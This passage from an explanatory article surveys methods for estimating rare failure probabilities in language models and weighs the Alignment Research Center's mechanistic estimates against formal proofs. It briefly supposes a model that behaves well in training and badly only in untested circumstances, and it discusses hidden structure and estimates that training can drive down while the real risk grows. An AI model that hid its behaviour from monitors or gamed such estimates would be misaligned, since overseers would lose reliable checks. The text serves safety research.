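For trained models, researchers so far rely on methods that run the model but get more from each run than plain sampling does. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods on three small transformers with one, two and four layers. They drew random inputs from eight distributions, such as strings of Python code fragments, and asked how often the model would rank a particular token first. They chose tokens whose probabilities, measured with 4.3 billion runs, were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They allowed each estimation method 65,536 runs.

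Two of the methods use importance sampling. They search for inputs that favour the target token, sample those inputs more often, and correct for the change by weighting the results. If an input is sampled 1,000 times as often as before, each target token it produces counts as a thousandth of one. This works only if the search finds inputs that produce the target.

Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) can give an estimate even when none of the sampled runs is a success. It records the model's final activations, splits each set into two uncorrelated parts, and recombines parts from different runs as if they were independent. It gets 4.3 billion artificial combinations from 65,536 runs. All three methods did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

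Wu and Hilton produced that ranking after adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an operator wouldn't have. They made the adjustment because the methods often returned an estimate of exactly zero, for which the chosen score is infinite. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) repeated the comparison with a score that stays finite at zero and needs no such adjustment. The importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. QLD never did this, but it tended to overestimate the probabilities, especially for these tokens.

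Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that reaches a rare event in stages. It keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target token, generates new ones like them, and repeats. If each stage keeps a tenth of the activations, six stages reach an event with a probability of one in a million. The method's estimates were centred closer to the truth than QLD's but varied more from token to token.

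Which of the two is better depends on how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. Suppose method A always gives a probability six times too high, while method B is five times too high half the time and five times too low the other half. The table gives two scores for each method, and lower is better. The first score penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, while the second, which Wu and Hilton used, penalises underestimates more.

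| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the logarithm | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Itakura–Saito loss | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The same reversal appeared in the real tests. With symmetric penalties, the staged method did better than QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models, and about as well or better on the two-layer model, depending on the score. With heavy penalties for underestimates, QLD did better. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the method that overestimates may suit a cautious audit for catastrophic risks, while the less biased one may suit an application that can't tolerate many false alarms. But a method that tends to overestimate doesn't provide an upper bound, because its estimate for the next token could still be too low.

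*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) applied the staged approach to whole responses. The method needs only a model's answers, so it also works on commercial models. It turns random numbers into short prompts using a second language model's token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. The researchers estimated how often a prompt would cause a runaway response of at least 20,000 tokens. The table shows how the results changed with the source of the embeddings.

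| Model tested | With its own embeddings | With embeddings from Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.5% | 0.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.3% | 0.4% |

For Nemotron Nano, the choice of prompts changes the estimate nearly 60-fold. A failure probability depends on both the model and the distribution of inputs, and these artificial prompts are unlike those that people write. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the figures as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not to predict how often users will see the problem. A proof would also require choosing a distribution of inputs, since a certified failure rate applies to one distribution.

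With the Qwen3-0.6B prompts, the estimate was 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting. The Claude estimate took 3,700 runs, and plain sampling would have found about one runaway response in that many. The method agreed with plain sampling in the four configurations of open-weight models where Eshra and colleagues could compare the two. They make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer events.

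### The Center's argument for estimates without proof

Search and sampling can detect a failure only by finding an example of it, a weakness that the Center wants to avoid. If a model behaved well whenever it could be in training and badly only in circumstances that no tester has reproduced, they would find nothing. Wu and Hilton illustrate the difference between finding an example and estimating its probability with a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length string that looks random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular string, but treating the output as random immediately gives a good estimate of that string's probability.

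The Alignment Research Center calls its preferred methods "mechanistic". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an essay giving one Center researcher's personal view, acknowledges that the term has no clear definition. The working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen.

The essay's example is the share of whole numbers up to 2³⁰ that have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and finds that 530 have an even number. Sampling gives an estimate of 53%. The mechanistic estimate starts by presuming that even and odd counts are equally likely and that one number's result is unrelated to another's. The 1,000 results then give no information about the other billion numbers, so the estimate rises only from 50% to 50.000003%. When the essay appeared, only the first presumption had been proved. According to the essay, the second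 would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed.

The Alignment Research Center's general conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any network design and any level of precision, some mechanistic method does at least as well as sampling on average over random networks of that design. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes similar estimators that the Center has built for other random problems, including logic puzzles and matrix permanents.

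The argument for estimating without proof is that a presumption of independence can be useful long before anyone can prove it, and may be useful even if no short proof exists. In its essay, the Alignment Research Center concedes that an estimate based on this presumption can be badly wrong, but argues that a large error always has a structural cause, and that someone who finds the cause can give it to the estimator as advice. For a trained network, the advice would describe what the network has learned. The Center also acknowledges that it doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

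Someone may have hidden the structure on purpose. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing more than running it would. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, an analyst with only the finished weights could not find the advice. The Center therefore plans to observe training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

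### The case for insisting on proof

Anyone can check a proof without trusting the person who wrote it, but checking an estimate requires knowing the true probability, which can't be measured accurately for the rarest events. Even 4.3 billion runs contain only about four occurrences of an event with a probability of one in a billion, so the measured probability is uncertain by about half. Nobody could make such a check for a large language model, because each run takes far more computation.

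An estimate's small average error over random networks is no evidence of its accuracy on a particular trained network. A valid proof applies to the specific network it analyzes, however that network was produced. If the analysis is too crude, an operator can see that the bound is too wide to be useful, but can't tell a bad estimate from a good one just by looking at it.

Proof matters most when training uses the monitor's output. The Center hopes eventually to train models to lower their estimated probability of catastrophe, and acknowledges that this requires an estimator that stays accurate under such training. In the sum of 300 terms, suppose training shrinks every term's range by a fifth but also makes all the terms equal. An estimate that assumes independence then falls from 3 in 10 million to about 2 in 10 billion, while the true probability of failure rises to 40%.

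A bound can't improve in this way while the danger grows, because it already allows for every possible dependence. After the same change it falls from 300 to 240, still far above the limit of 50, so the network fails the check. To pass, training would have to shrink each term to a sixth of its original range. The network would then be safe however its terms depended on one another, but it would lose most of the range it might need for its task.
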